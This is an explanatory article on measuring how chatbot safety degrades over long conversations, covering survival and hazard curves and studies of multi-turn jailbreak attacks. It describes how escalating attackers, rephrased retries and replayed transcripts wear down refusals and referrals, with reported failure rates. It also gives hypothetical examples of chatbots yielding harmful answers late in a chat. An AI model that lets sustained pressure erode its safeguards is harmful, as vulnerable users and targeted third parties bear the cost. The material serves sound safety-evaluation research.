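# How language model safety declines over a conversation: the shape and steepness of the curves across model families and generations

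## What the curves measure

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation so far. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests and to steer people in distress towards human help. On 26 August 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that these safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". A user who mentions suicidal intent may get a hotline number at first but, many messages later, an answer that the safeguards are meant to prevent. A day later, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reported the same admission from a spokesperson, alongside the case of Matt and Maria Raine, a California couple who say that ChatGPT assisted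 in the suicide of their 16-year-old son.

The admission came without measurements. "Many messages" could mean thirty or three thousand. OpenAI gave no failure rate for short conversations, none for long ones, and no length at which the trouble starts. The post's one performance figure, a drop of more than 25% in poor responses to mental health emergencies, compares GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o and has nothing to do with length. (Figures on long conversations came later, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).)

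A safety decline curve plots some measure of safe behaviour against the length of the conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) plots such curves for three open-weight models. An adversarial user repeatedly pressed each model for the same harmful content. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies.

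### Turns, families and generations

A turn is one user message and the model's reply. Salmani and Lewis instead measure "depth" in single messages, starting from zero, so their depth 11 is the model's sixth reply, and their longest conversations, at depth 101, contain 51 replies. Anyone who read depth as turns would think the models had lasted about twice as long as they did.

A model family is the line of models that a company releases under one name, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama or xAI's Grok. A generation is a release within that line. Families also contain models of different sizes, such as GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, and if a comparison mixes sizes and generations, a difference in size can look like a difference in generation. A newer generation isn't necessarily safer on every measure. In Anthropic's evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.1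 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had, but it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in conversations of several turns.

### Three kinds of safe behaviour

Refusal means declining to give the harmful part of what the user asked for. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get into an ex-partner's email account. The chatbot declines and offers advice on securing their own account. Fifteen turns later, after a friendly talk about the breakup, the same person asks again "just to understand how it works", and the chatbot lists the steps. This counts as a failure to refuse, even if the list ends with a reminder to respect other people's privacy.

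Referral means directing a user at risk to a helpline, a professional or a trusted person. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to refer users to specific services, including the 988 line in the United States and Samaritans in Britain. In a hypothetical failure, a student writes at turn 2 that she sees no point in going on, and the chatbot gives her a helpline number and asks whether she could call her sister. At turn 40 she writes almost the same sentence, and the chatbot answers warmly and tells her it is listening, but doesn't suggest contacting anyone else.

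Policy adherence means keeping to rules set by the developer or operator. Suppose the operator of a sleep-tracking app tells its chatbot not to act as a therapist. The chatbot tells a user at turn 3 that it cannot diagnose anything, but by turn 25 it tells him that he has an anxiety disorder and proposes weekly sessions. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested for such lapses, including promising that the user will be fine, acting as a doctor or case manager, and hinting that the chatbot is the user's main support. They wrote their rules for the test rather than taking them from any company's policy, which matters when comparing their numbers with a developer's own.

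A reply can refer the user elsewhere for help without refusing the request. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026), which tests medication advice for people who say they will treat themselves, counts a reply as unsafe if it supplies a usable treatment, even if it also includes warnings or referrals. A study that checked only for a referral would pass the same reply if it included one.

Excessive caution can also make a curve look better than it should. A chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect refusal score at every turn but be useless. Anthropic therefore reports, in a post on user well-being, how often its models refuse harmless requests about suicide and self-harm (0.075% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5), and it tests longer conversations for over-refusal as well as over-sharing.

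### Where the test conversations come from

Real conversations are hard to compare because no two users type the same things, so researchers construct conversations in three main ways.

In scripted tests, researchers fix the user's messages in advance and send the same ones to every model. Jamil and Schmitt used 500 three-turn scenarios, drafted by a language model and reviewed by two physicians. In the first message, the user describes a serious condition, announces a plan to self-treat and asks for medication guidance. Two follow-up messages pursue the same aim from other angles. They ran all 500 scenarios on eight models, producing 4,000 conversations. Each model saw its own earlier replies. Scripting is the cleanest way to compare models, but the user's messages can't respond to what the model writes. Scripts also take a lot of human work, as Jia, Shen and colleagues point out in *One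 Battle After Another* (2025), so they tend to be short. *SimulatorArena* (2025) criticizes pre-written user messages for leading to shallow and unnatural conversations.

A simulated user is a language model that plays the human and reacts to what the tested model writes. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-5.2 play 50 invented patients, each with a background, a psychological weak point and a plan for gradually raising the pressure, in conversations of up to 20 turns. They also ran an intermediate version in which the patient followed a preset path and ignored the tested model's answers. Simulation makes long, responsive conversations easy to produce, but two models never face quite the same user. The users differ even more in Salmani and Lewis's design, where a second copy of each tested model plays the adversary against it.

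The simulator can fail too. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a benchmark of how models answer children, the model playing the child sometimes refused to ask the sensitive follow-up questions, and the researchers had to suppress its refusals to run the test. Few studies check whether simulated users resemble real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) observes that researchers usually validate a simulator by checking whether it produces similar scores to real dialogues, and often don't check whether the dialogues themselves look like real ones.

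A replayed conversation is an existing one that the tested model has to continue. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, related to their use of chatbots. The tested model receives the original transcript up to one of the user's messages and writes a reply, which the researchers score and discard. For the next message, they return to the original transcript, including the original chatbot's answer. No other method comes as close to what distressed users actually write. But the tested model never continues from its own replies, so the result shows how it behaves at a point in the conversation that another model reached. Anthropic calls this technique "prefilling" and uses it with real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. It notes that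 a model reads the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them.

The best evidence on how much the choice of how to produce user messages matters comes from ordinary tasks, not safety tests. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep track of a user's changing requirements, and ran the same 200 cases with user messages produced in several ways. Models passed 36.5% of the cases with a simulated user that reacted to their replies, 35.0% with user messages frozen from an earlier run, and 43.5% with fixed templates.

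Those gaps are modest, but swapping conversation histories between models had a much larger effect. Chen and colleagues took cases where one model had passed and another had failed, and gave the failing model the passing model's entire history before the last question. This turned 62.5% of the failures into passes. Giving the passing model the failing model's history turned 60.4% of passes into failures. No verdicts changed when models were given their own histories again.

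It seems likely that safety behaves similarly to some degree. If so, results from a replayed conversation reflect both the tested model and the original model. In the DelusionEval transcripts, the original model was GPT-4o at least 64% of the time, in conversations the researchers selected because they contained the harmful behaviour.

### The judge

To plot a curve, researchers need a judge to label the replies, which is sometimes a person but far more often a language model. Salmani and Lewis used Llama Guard 4, a classifier that returns either "safe" or "unsafe". Jamil and Schmitt had GPT-4o apply three labels, including a middle one, "leaky", for replies that disclose relevant drug information without recommending anything. The curve then changes depending on whether researchers count leaky replies as safe or unsafe.

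Model judges vary in how well they match human labels. Two physicians labelled 400 of the TAF-MED conversations, and GPT-4o agreed with the labels they settled on for 94.3% of replies. For DelusionEval, GPT-5.1 scored each reply from 0 to 10 on each kind of behaviour, with a separate cut-off for each kind, a method that had matched human labels 77.9% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from the task itself. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate replies about mental health, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

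A judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in twenty at every turn lowers the whole curve by up to five points but barely changes its slope. Errors are a bigger problem when their rate changes with conversation length, because they can then distort the slope. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that a judge who reads the full conversation may be swayed by the increasingly adversarial text before the reply, which could make safety appear to decline when it hasn't.

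### Level and slope

A curve has a level, which is how safe the model is at the first turn, and a slope, which is how fast its safety changes over later turns. For example, in hypothetical 20-turn conversations, Model A gives a safe reply 90% of the time at every turn, while Model B's rate starts at 99% and falls in a straight line to 70%.

| Turn | Model A, safe replies | Model B, safe replies |
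|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 90% | 93% |
| 10 | 90% | 85% |
| 20 | 90% | 70% |

B scores nine points higher than A on a single-message test. Its score then falls by about 1.5 points a turn, drops below A's at turn 7 and ends 20 points behind. Which model is safer therefore depends on how long the conversation lasts. A's score stays level, but one in ten of its replies is unsafe, so a 20-turn conversation contains two unsafe replies on average. The share of conversations with no unsafe reply so far (the survival curve) can keep falling even when the per-turn rate is constant.

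Real models show the same pattern in the quality of their answers. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' questions and follow-ups, scores answers out of 100. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on later ones, and GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5 lost about twice as many points but still scored higher on the later questions, so a steep decline can simply reflect a high starting score.

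Some researchers summarize the decline as a single number. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* fits a straight line to the quality scores, with a separate starting level for each conversation, and reports the average loss per turn. Quality often fell over the conversation even for models with high single-turn scores. The average is convenient, but it doesn't distinguish a steady decline from a long level stretch that ends in a drop.

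A slope also reflects changes other than length. As a conversation goes on, the user repeats the request, context builds up, and the model's earlier concessions remain in the transcript. Salmani and Lewis warn that these all change together in their experiments, and they describe their result as a decline under sustained persistence. In a scripted test, the questions also differ between turns, so a dip at turn 2 may be partly due to the question asked at that turn.

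### What the comparison has to settle

OpenAI's wording, that parts of the training "may degrade", suggests a gradual decline. But its example, in which the model gives a hotline number early on and a harmful answer much later, would fit a sudden decline just as well. The difference matters to developers because a monitor has some chance of detecting a gradual decline before it leads to harm, and much less chance of detecting a sudden one in time.

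Better single-turn scores don't show whether newer models, or models that reason before answering, decline less over a conversation, because those scores measure only the level of safety and not how quickly it falls. A reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate thinking before its reply, might help it detect where a conversation has been heading, but it might also have no effect on the rate of decline.

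The curves are hard to compare across the three studies. TAF-MED stops after three turns, Cheng and colleagues stop after 20 or at the first violation, and Salmani and Lewis always continue to 51. The user follows a script in one study and pushes the model in the other two. The judges apply different definitions of unsafe, and no model appears in more than one study. A steeper curve in one study than in another may therefore reflect a weaker model, a more insistent user or a stricter judge.

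## Failure per turn, first failure and risk of failure

The same conversations can produce three quite different curves, depending on what researchers count. The per-turn unsafe rate is the share of all replies at a given turn that are unsafe. The survival curve gives the share of conversations with no unsafe reply so far. The hazard is the chance of an unsafe reply at a given turn in a conversation that has had none before. Here are all three for five invented conversations, one of which ends after two turns.

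| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Conversation B | safe | unsafe | safe | safe |
| Conversation C | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Conversation D | unsafe | safe | unsafe | safe |
| Conversation E | safe | safe | (ended) | (ended) |
| **Per-turn unsafe rate** | 20% | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| **Hazard** | 20% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
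| **Survival** | 80% | 60% | 30% | 30% |

Conversation D adds to the per-turn failure rate at turn 3 even though it had already failed at turn 1. The hazard at turn 3 is calculated only from A and C, the two conversations still running without a failure. Conversation B recovers after turn 2, which lowers the later per-turn rates but does not change the hazard or the survival curve. Such recoveries also happen in real tests. Of the 2,521 medication conversations that Jamil and Schmitt found unsafe at the second turn, 495 were safe again at the third.

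Let n(t) be the number of conversations that reach turn t with no unsafe reply so far, and d(t) the number of these in which the reply at turn t is unsafe. Then:

- per-turn unsafe rate: u(t) = unsafe replies at turn t / all replies at turn t
- hazard: h(t) = d(t) / n(t)
- survival: S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The collapse rate excludes conversations that fail on the first turn, so for a test of T turns it equals 1 − S(T)/S(1). In the table, that is 1 − 30/80, or 62.5%.

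Whether a test continues after a failure affects which curves it can produce. Cheng and colleagues stopped each conversation at the first violation, so their data give the time to that violation but no per-turn failure rate after it. Salmani and Lewis never stopped early, so they could plot per-turn rates.

### Conversations that end without a failure

Conversation E is awkward because nobody knows what the model would have done at turn 3. Statisticians call such an observation censored, meaning that it ends before the event they are studying. A conversation that stays safe to the end of a test is also censored, since a ten-turn test doesn't show what would happen at turn 11.

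The 30% survival in the table is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which uses the survival formula above and counts E in n(t) only for the two turns it lasted. Treating E as a conversation that survived all four turns would wrongly put survival at two in five, or 40%. Excluding E entirely would wrongly put it at one in four, or 25%.

Kaplan and Meier (1958), in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, illustrated the method with a durability test. Of 100 items tested for two years, 30 survive the first year and 15 survive the second. Another 1,000 items join a year later and are observed for only one year, which 250 survive. In the two batches combined, 280 of 1,100 items survive their first year, or 25.5%. Half of the 30 items followed into a second year survive it, so the estimated two-year survival rate is 12.7%. Dropping the 250 survivors that were not followed into a second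 year would leave 15 survivors out of 850, or 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call absurd.

The estimate assumes that the reason an observation stops is unrelated to the risk of failure. Chatbot tests can easily violate this assumption. If a simulated user gives up after several firm refusals, the safest conversations leave the sample early and the curve overstates the risk. The curve understates the risk if a filter cuts off conversations that are likely to fail.

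Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) used Kaplan-Meier curves in *SaFeR-Steer* to test a training method for models that read both images and text. A judge scored each reply for safety from −3 to 3, and a conversation failed at its first score below 2. Conversations that did not fail within ten turns counted as censored. Survival for the untrained models fell quickly and often dropped below 50%, while survival for the trained versions stayed higher on all five test sets. The advantage held when Hu and colleagues moved the cut-off.

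### A constant risk

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of giving an unsafe reply at every turn, whatever has happened before. Its per-turn unsafe rate and its hazard both stay at 5%, so the model never gets worse. But the chance of getting through 20 turns without a failure is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so about 64% of conversations contain a failure by turn 20.

| Turn | Per-turn unsafe rate | Hazard | Survival |
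|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 5% | 5% | 77% |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 60% |
| 20 | 5% | 5% | 36% |

A survival curve falls whenever there is any risk of failure, so the decline in the last column does not by itself show that the model's safeguards weaken over the conversation. The useful comparison is with the curve that a constant risk would produce.

A published per-turn rate can be converted into a survival curve only if failures at different turns are independent. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on training models for safety over several turns, relies on a bound that holds without independence, namely that the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the per-turn risks. Over 20 turns at 5% each, that sum is 100%, so the bound gives no information. The following patterns all have the same flat per-turn rate of 5%.

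| Pattern over 20 turns | Conversations with a failure | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation in 20 is unsafe at every turn, the rest never | 5% | 5% at turn 1, then zero |
| Each reply carries an independent 5% risk | 64% | 5% throughout |
| Every conversation fails exactly once, at evenly spread turns | 100% | 5% at turn 1, rising to 100% at turn 20 |

These are three very different products for a company deciding whether a chatbot is fit for long conversations. When a study publishes only per-turn rates, readers can't tell the three apart, even if it measured every reply perfectly.

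### A mixture of risks

A pooled hazard can also fall even if each scenario's risk stays constant. For example, a set of 1,000 scenarios might contain 500 fragile ones, with a 40% risk of failure at every turn, and 500 robust ones, with a 2% risk.

| Turn | Fragile scenarios left | Robust scenarios left | First failures | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 210 | 21% |
| 2 | 300 | 490 | 130 | 16% |
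| 3 | 180 | 480 | 82 | 12% |

If the conversations continued after their first failure, the per-turn unsafe rate would stay at 21%. The pooled hazard still falls to about 2.5% by turn 10, because the fragile scenarios fail early and drop out of the calculation, leaving an increasingly robust group. This fall can make the model look as if it becomes safer as the conversation goes on.

Demographers have known about this effect for decades. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the example of people released from prison, who become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. That might be because individuals reform over time, but the same curve also appears if there are two groups, "the reformed and the incorrigible", each with its own constant risk.

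Harmful requests do seem to differ in this way. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 of them as single messages to four small open-weight models (7 to 12 billion parameters), 20 times each, varying only the settings for randomness. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got a different verdict on at least one try. The rest got the same verdict every time, usually a refusal. Verdicts varied most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for the 15 requests about self-harm. These proportions may not carry over to long conversations with larger models, but it seems unlikely that every scenario in a test set carries the same risk.

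Mixing scenarios with different risks can only pull the pooled hazard down over time. If the risk in each scenario is constant, the pooled hazard can stay level or fall but can't rise. A rising pooled hazard is therefore good evidence that the risk goes up in at least some scenarios, unless the user's messages also get harder. A falling one is weak evidence that the model becomes safer. Even a level one may hide a decline in safety, since Vaupel and Yashin show that the pooled hazard can rise more slowly than the hazard in either of the groups it combines.

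Pooling scenarios also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two models both have a 2% risk of failure per turn in the robust half of the scenarios, while in the fragile half the weaker model has a 40% risk and the stronger one 20%. At turn 1 their pooled hazards are 21% and 11%. By turn 5 the order has reversed, with 6.7% for the weaker model and 7.5% for the stronger, even though the weaker model is not safer in any scenario. This happens because it has already failed in most of the scenarios where it was going to fail. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* describes the same problem in medical trials, where the patients most at risk leave the two treatment groups at different rates. Survival curves still rank the two models correctly, with the stronger model's curve above the weaker one's at every turn.

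### Models argued out of correct answers

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, October 2025) applied these tools on a large scale, with data from nine models and 36,951 turns. The researchers drew on a set of 700 questions covering 39 academic subjects, from elementary to professional level. They kept only the conversations in which the first answer was correct, then challenged the model up to eight times. The challenges used eight fixed templates, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a claim that an expert or most other people disagreed. They counted the first wrong answer as the event and censored conversations that stayed correct through round eight.

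The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o, an open-weight GPT model with 120 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5, Mistral Large and Qwen 3. Most are well behind the current generation.

The strongest predictor of failure was an abrupt change from one user message to the next. Li and colleagues converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the distance between consecutive messages. For GPT-4o, a one-unit increase in this distance was associated with a hazard about 4.7 times as high on average, though the effect changed during the conversation. The total distance covered so far seemed to have the opposite effect, lengthening the expected time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6, depending on the model. Li and colleagues conclude that models adapt to a conversation that changes gradually.

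The finding about abrupt changes is plausible, but the challenges came from templates, so the distance between two messages depends largely on which kind of challenge followed which. The measure may partly reflect that some challenges are more persuasive than others. The claim that accumulated change is protective is weaker. Conversations that survive several rounds are a selected group, as in the mixture above, so their lower risk doesn't have to come from adaptation. The paper also describes the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change as high-risk. Their median survival was 4.2 rounds, against nearly eight for the low-risk group, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

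Li and colleagues also turned one of their statistical models into a warning system and tested it on 140 conversations they had set aside. It gave a warning before the failure in 76% of the 88 conversations that failed, typically two turns ahead, and a false alarm in 19% of the 52 that didn't. The test was retrospective, so no one acted on the warnings.

These results measure consistency, not safety. Nobody in these conversations asks for anything harmful, and a model that abandons a correct answer about statistics might still refuse to explain how to build a weapon. The study is useful here for its method, and perhaps as a hint that the content of the latest message can matter more than the number of turns before it.

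### Why mean turns to failure misleads

Summarizing a survival curve by the average number of turns a model lasts requires deciding what to do with the conversations in which it never fails. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a testing platform first released in March 2026, is a good example of what happens when researchers leave those conversations out.

An attacker model pursued 200 harmful goals against each of six models, escalating its requests over up to ten turns. A separate judge, GPT-5.2, labelled the replies, and a run ended when the tested model fully complied. The first two columns of figures below come from Wang and colleagues. The last column is calculated from those two, counting each run without a failure as ten turns.

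| Model | Runs with a failure | Mean turns to failure, failed runs only | Mean turns, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 5.8 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 20% | 7.0 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 6.4 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 34% | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 6.3 | 8.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in least often of the models tested, in 13% of runs, but its failures came soonest, at a mean of 5.8 turns. That mean covers only the runs that failed, about 26 out of 200. Under a different attack, which applied heavy pressure from the start, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never fully complied, so it had no mean. A model that failed only once under that attack, at turn 2, would have had a mean of 2 and looked much worse on this measure.

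Wang and colleagues warn against reading the figure as a speed of failure. In their own tests, the mean turn of failure among runs where the model failed fell for all six models (from 5.8 to 4.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6) when the escalating attacker also switched between text, images and other formats from turn to turn. But when they included all the runs, with those that had no failure censored at turn 10, they found no evidence that the new attack worked sooner or more often.

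The last column of the table gives the restricted mean survival time, which is the average number of turns before failure within a fixed limit, or the area under the survival curve up to that limit. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, reported it for a 20-step game in which AI agents could take a small reward immediately or wait for a larger one. The average was about 16.5 steps across all runs, including the 82% in which the agent waited to the end, though some models failed mostly in the early steps. The measure uses every run, but its value depends on the limit, so a ten-turn figure isn't comparable with a 20-turn one.

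Even with the right average, the measured failure rate depends heavily on the definition of failure. If partial compliance also counts, the share of failed runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rises from 13% to 49%.

### Is it mostly repeated trying?

A user who makes a harmful request ten times gives the model ten chances to comply. Larsen's experiment shows that a model's answers vary from one try to the next, so some failures in long conversations would happen even if the conversation itself had no effect on the model. On this view, much of the apparent decline in safety comes from repeated attempts.

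If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this formula describes repeated attacks on individual prompts. They used 159 harmful prompts and several leading models of the time.

In *AutoAdv* (2025), a study of automated attacks, the attacker succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% of the time within five. Repeated trying could account for the entire increase, since at least one of five independent tries would succeed about 88% of the time if each had a 35% chance. The paper instead attributes part of the increase to long interactions weakening the model's defences.

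That calculation probably overstates what repeated trying can achieve, because it assumes that every prompt has the same 35% chance. If half the prompts had a 68% chance and half had 2%, the average would still be 35%, but five tries would succeed only about 55% of the time. Extra tries add little for prompts that would succeed on the first try or that have almost no chance. Schaeffer and colleagues found this kind of spread. Average success rose much more slowly than success on each prompt, because a few prompts had a tiny chance per try. So 88% is the most that blind repetition could achieve, and a result of 86% suggests that something else contributed. That could be erosion, but the attacker also adapted its messages to the model's replies, so its later tries may simply have been better.

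*MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests the components of attack methods separately, makes the related point that when one attack beats another, the reason may be "simply a larger search budget". A fair test would give both attacks the same number of tries. Wang and colleagues come close to this. One of their attack methods rewrites its request after each attempt but sends every version in a new conversation, so the tested model never sees the earlier attempts. With the same ten-try limit, this method obtained full compliance in 75% of runs on average, compared with 28% for the escalating conversations and 3% for a single direct request. High failure rates therefore don't require accumulated context. It may even have made the attacks less effective in this comparison, though the methods also differed in how they phrased their requests.

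Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*. They took successful multi-turn attacks, removed the earliest user messages and reran the rest in a new conversation. On average, about half of the original messages were enough. This is evidence against the idea that safeguards wear down steadily over the whole exchange. The result doesn't fit pure repetition either, since the last message often wasn't enough by itself. The attacker may also have needed the discarded turns to work out what to ask later. The answer probably varies by task and model, since *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) found that both affected whether multi-turn methods beat single-turn ones.

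The cleanest test would be to send one fixed message many times in a new conversation and many times at, say, turn 15. The unsafe rate should be the same in both places if failures come only from repeated trying, and higher at turn 15 if the conversation itself makes the model less safe. Researchers would also need to test the message after an equally long conversation about something harmless, to separate the effect of length from the effect of what the user and the model have already written. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) includes a length-matched control of this kind for ordinary tasks. It replays finished conversations with the user's messages held fixed and changes the model's earlier replies, in one version a single reply at a time. The same design would work for refusals.

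Researchers would also need to run each scenario many times. With one run per scenario, they can only estimate a hazard pooled across scenarios. That hazard could fall because the model becomes more careful, or because the fragile scenarios fail early and leave the robust ones. Running each scenario 50 times would let them estimate its hazard separately and check whether it rises over the conversation.

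## Gradual decline and sudden failure

A judge labels each reply safe or unsafe, so the labels in a single conversation can only change in jumps, even if the chance of an unsafe reply rises gradually. Researchers can estimate that chance at a given turn by generating the next reply many times from the same conversation history. In a gradual decline, the chance rises over many turns, for example from 5% to 8% to 12%. In a sudden failure, it stays roughly level, jumps within a turn or two, for example from 5% to 85%, and then stays high.

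The same words describe the per-turn unsafe rate averaged over many conversations. The average is gradual if the rate rises in small steps throughout the test, and threshold-like if most of the rise comes at one turn. An average can be gradual even when the individual conversations are not. In each of the five invented conversations below, the chance of a safe reply drops from 95% to 15% in a single step.

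| Chance of a safe reply | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A | 95% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Conversation B | 95% | 95% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Conversation C | 95% | 95% | 95% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Conversation D | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 15% | 15% |
| Conversation E | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 15% |
| **Average** | 95% | 79% | 63% | 47% | 31% | 15% |

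The average falls by 16 points each turn, although no conversation is ever near 47%. Five conversations that each lost 16 points per turn would produce the same bottom row.

### Smooth averages from abrupt changes

Psychologists know from learning curves that averaging across individuals can make sudden changes look gradual. *Slow or sudden*, a review of how animals learn, traces this objection to group averages to the 1930s, and *Revisiting Hebb* raises it for human memory. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated 50 learners who each jumped from guessing to near-perfect accuracy at different times, so the average rose smoothly. When they aligned the learners' curves at the point where each learner began a long run of mostly correct answers, the jump reappeared. People who sorted images by a simple rule showed the same pattern, with accuracy rising by about 40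 percentage points from one block of six trials to the next.

The obvious equivalent for chatbots, lining up conversations on their first unsafe reply, creates a jump even where none exists, because every earlier reply is safe by definition. A model with a constant 5% risk of giving an unsafe reply would show 0% unsafe replies before that point, 100% at it and 5% afterwards. Smith and Ell recognized a similar bias in their own method. They simulated learners with known accuracy before and after the jump, and found that the bias was negligible for a jump as large as the one they had observed.

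For chatbots, such a plot is most informative after the first failure. If the unsafe rate drops straight back to 5%, the failure was probably due to chance. If it stays at 85%, either something changed at that point or the conversation was prone to failure from the start.

A sharp drop in an average is easier to interpret than a gradual decline because many conversations must have changed at the same turn, though the test itself may have caused the change. In Jamil and Schmitt's medication scenarios, 54% of the conversations that began safely turned unsafe at the next reply, but the scripted pushback also began at that turn.

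### Three open models over 51 replies

Salmani and Lewis tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B on two harmful requests, one for medical guidance that should come from a professional and one about building weapons. They ran a short and a long version of the test.

In the short version, the model gave two alternative replies at every turn and the simulated user answered each in two ways, up to the model's sixth reply (depth 11 in the paper). This produced a tree of 2,048 paths, and there were ten trees for each model and request. In the long version, 2,500 conversations per model and request ran without branching to the model's 51st reply (depth 101). The table combines the results of both versions, and its last two columns are calculated from the others.

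| Model and request | Safe, 1st reply | Safe, 6th reply | Safe, 51st reply | Points lost per reply, 1st to 6th | Points lost per reply, 6th to 51st |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% | 8.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% | 9.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% | 11.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% | 7.8 | 0.4 |
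| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% | 9.6 | 0.4 |

On the medical request, Llama lost about 11 points per reply at first and about half a point per reply afterwards. The early slope is at least 18 times as steep as the later one in every row. Repeated attempts alone can't explain the difference, because they would leave the per-turn rate constant.

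The numbers fit abrupt switching as well as they fit a rapid loss followed by slow erosion. Suppose there is a constant 18% chance that a safe reply is followed by an unsafe one, and a constant 5% chance that an unsafe reply is followed by a safe one. If every first reply is safe, 43% of sixth replies and 22% of 51st replies will be safe, matching the figures for Llama on the medical request. Each conversation in this process flips between two states rather than gradually becoming less safe. The average has almost stopped falling by the 15th reply, so the later slope of half a point per reply would describe a short fall followed by a long flat stretch.

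This is probably only part of the explanation, because one of Salmani and Lewis's plots shows safety falling further near the end of the conversations. But three points on a curve are too few to distinguish between the two accounts.

The starting rates are also less reliable than they look. Each tree begins with only two replies, so ten trees give 20 first replies, and Gemma's 85% is 17 out of 20. Each row has more than 20,000 sixth replies, but they all descend from those 20.

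Each model also played the user, so a row reflects how well the model applies pressure as well as how well it resists it. Gemma's low figures may partly reflect its skill at applying pressure, while Llama, by far the smallest of the three, was tested against an equally small adversary. A single automated judge assigned the labels, and no human checked them. The design also doesn't isolate conversation length as the cause of the decline.

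Salmani and Lewis have some evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that the user just became more aggressive. The simulated user's messages became less openly harmful as the conversations went on. From roughly the 15th to 20th turn onwards, the judge rated around half or more of them as safe for much of the remaining conversation, while the model's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the accumulated conversation history was a cause. The evidence isn't conclusive because, as they acknowledge, an innocent-looking follow-up question can still pursue the original goal.

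### When first failures happen

Bogdanov and colleagues ran their 20-step waiting game 84,540 times with eight models and found that the shape of the hazard differed by model. A failure here means giving in early and involves no harmful content. The failure counts below exclude the small share of cases where the agent's stated reason fitted none of the researchers' categories.

| Hazard shape | Models | Failures |
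|---|---|---|
| Near-flat | GPT-4o-mini | 15 |
| | Claude 3 Haiku | 267 |
| Early spike | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4,545 |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 1,363 |
| Two peaks, early and late | Llama 3.1 8B | 2,123 |
| | Devstral Small | 1,183 |
| Varies within the paper | Qwen3-235B (near-flat or early spike) | 934 |
| | DeepSeek 3.1 (early spike or "context-sensitive") | 3,350 |

GPT-4o-mini's hazard was clearly low, but 15 failures spread over 20 steps say almost nothing about its shape.

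The early spikes may come from mixing fragile and robust scenarios. Some prompts told the agent to act as a child or to crave the treat, and the odds of giving in at any step were almost nine times as high for a "child" as for an "adult". The spike shrank when Bogdanov and colleagues removed the personas, as this explanation would predict.

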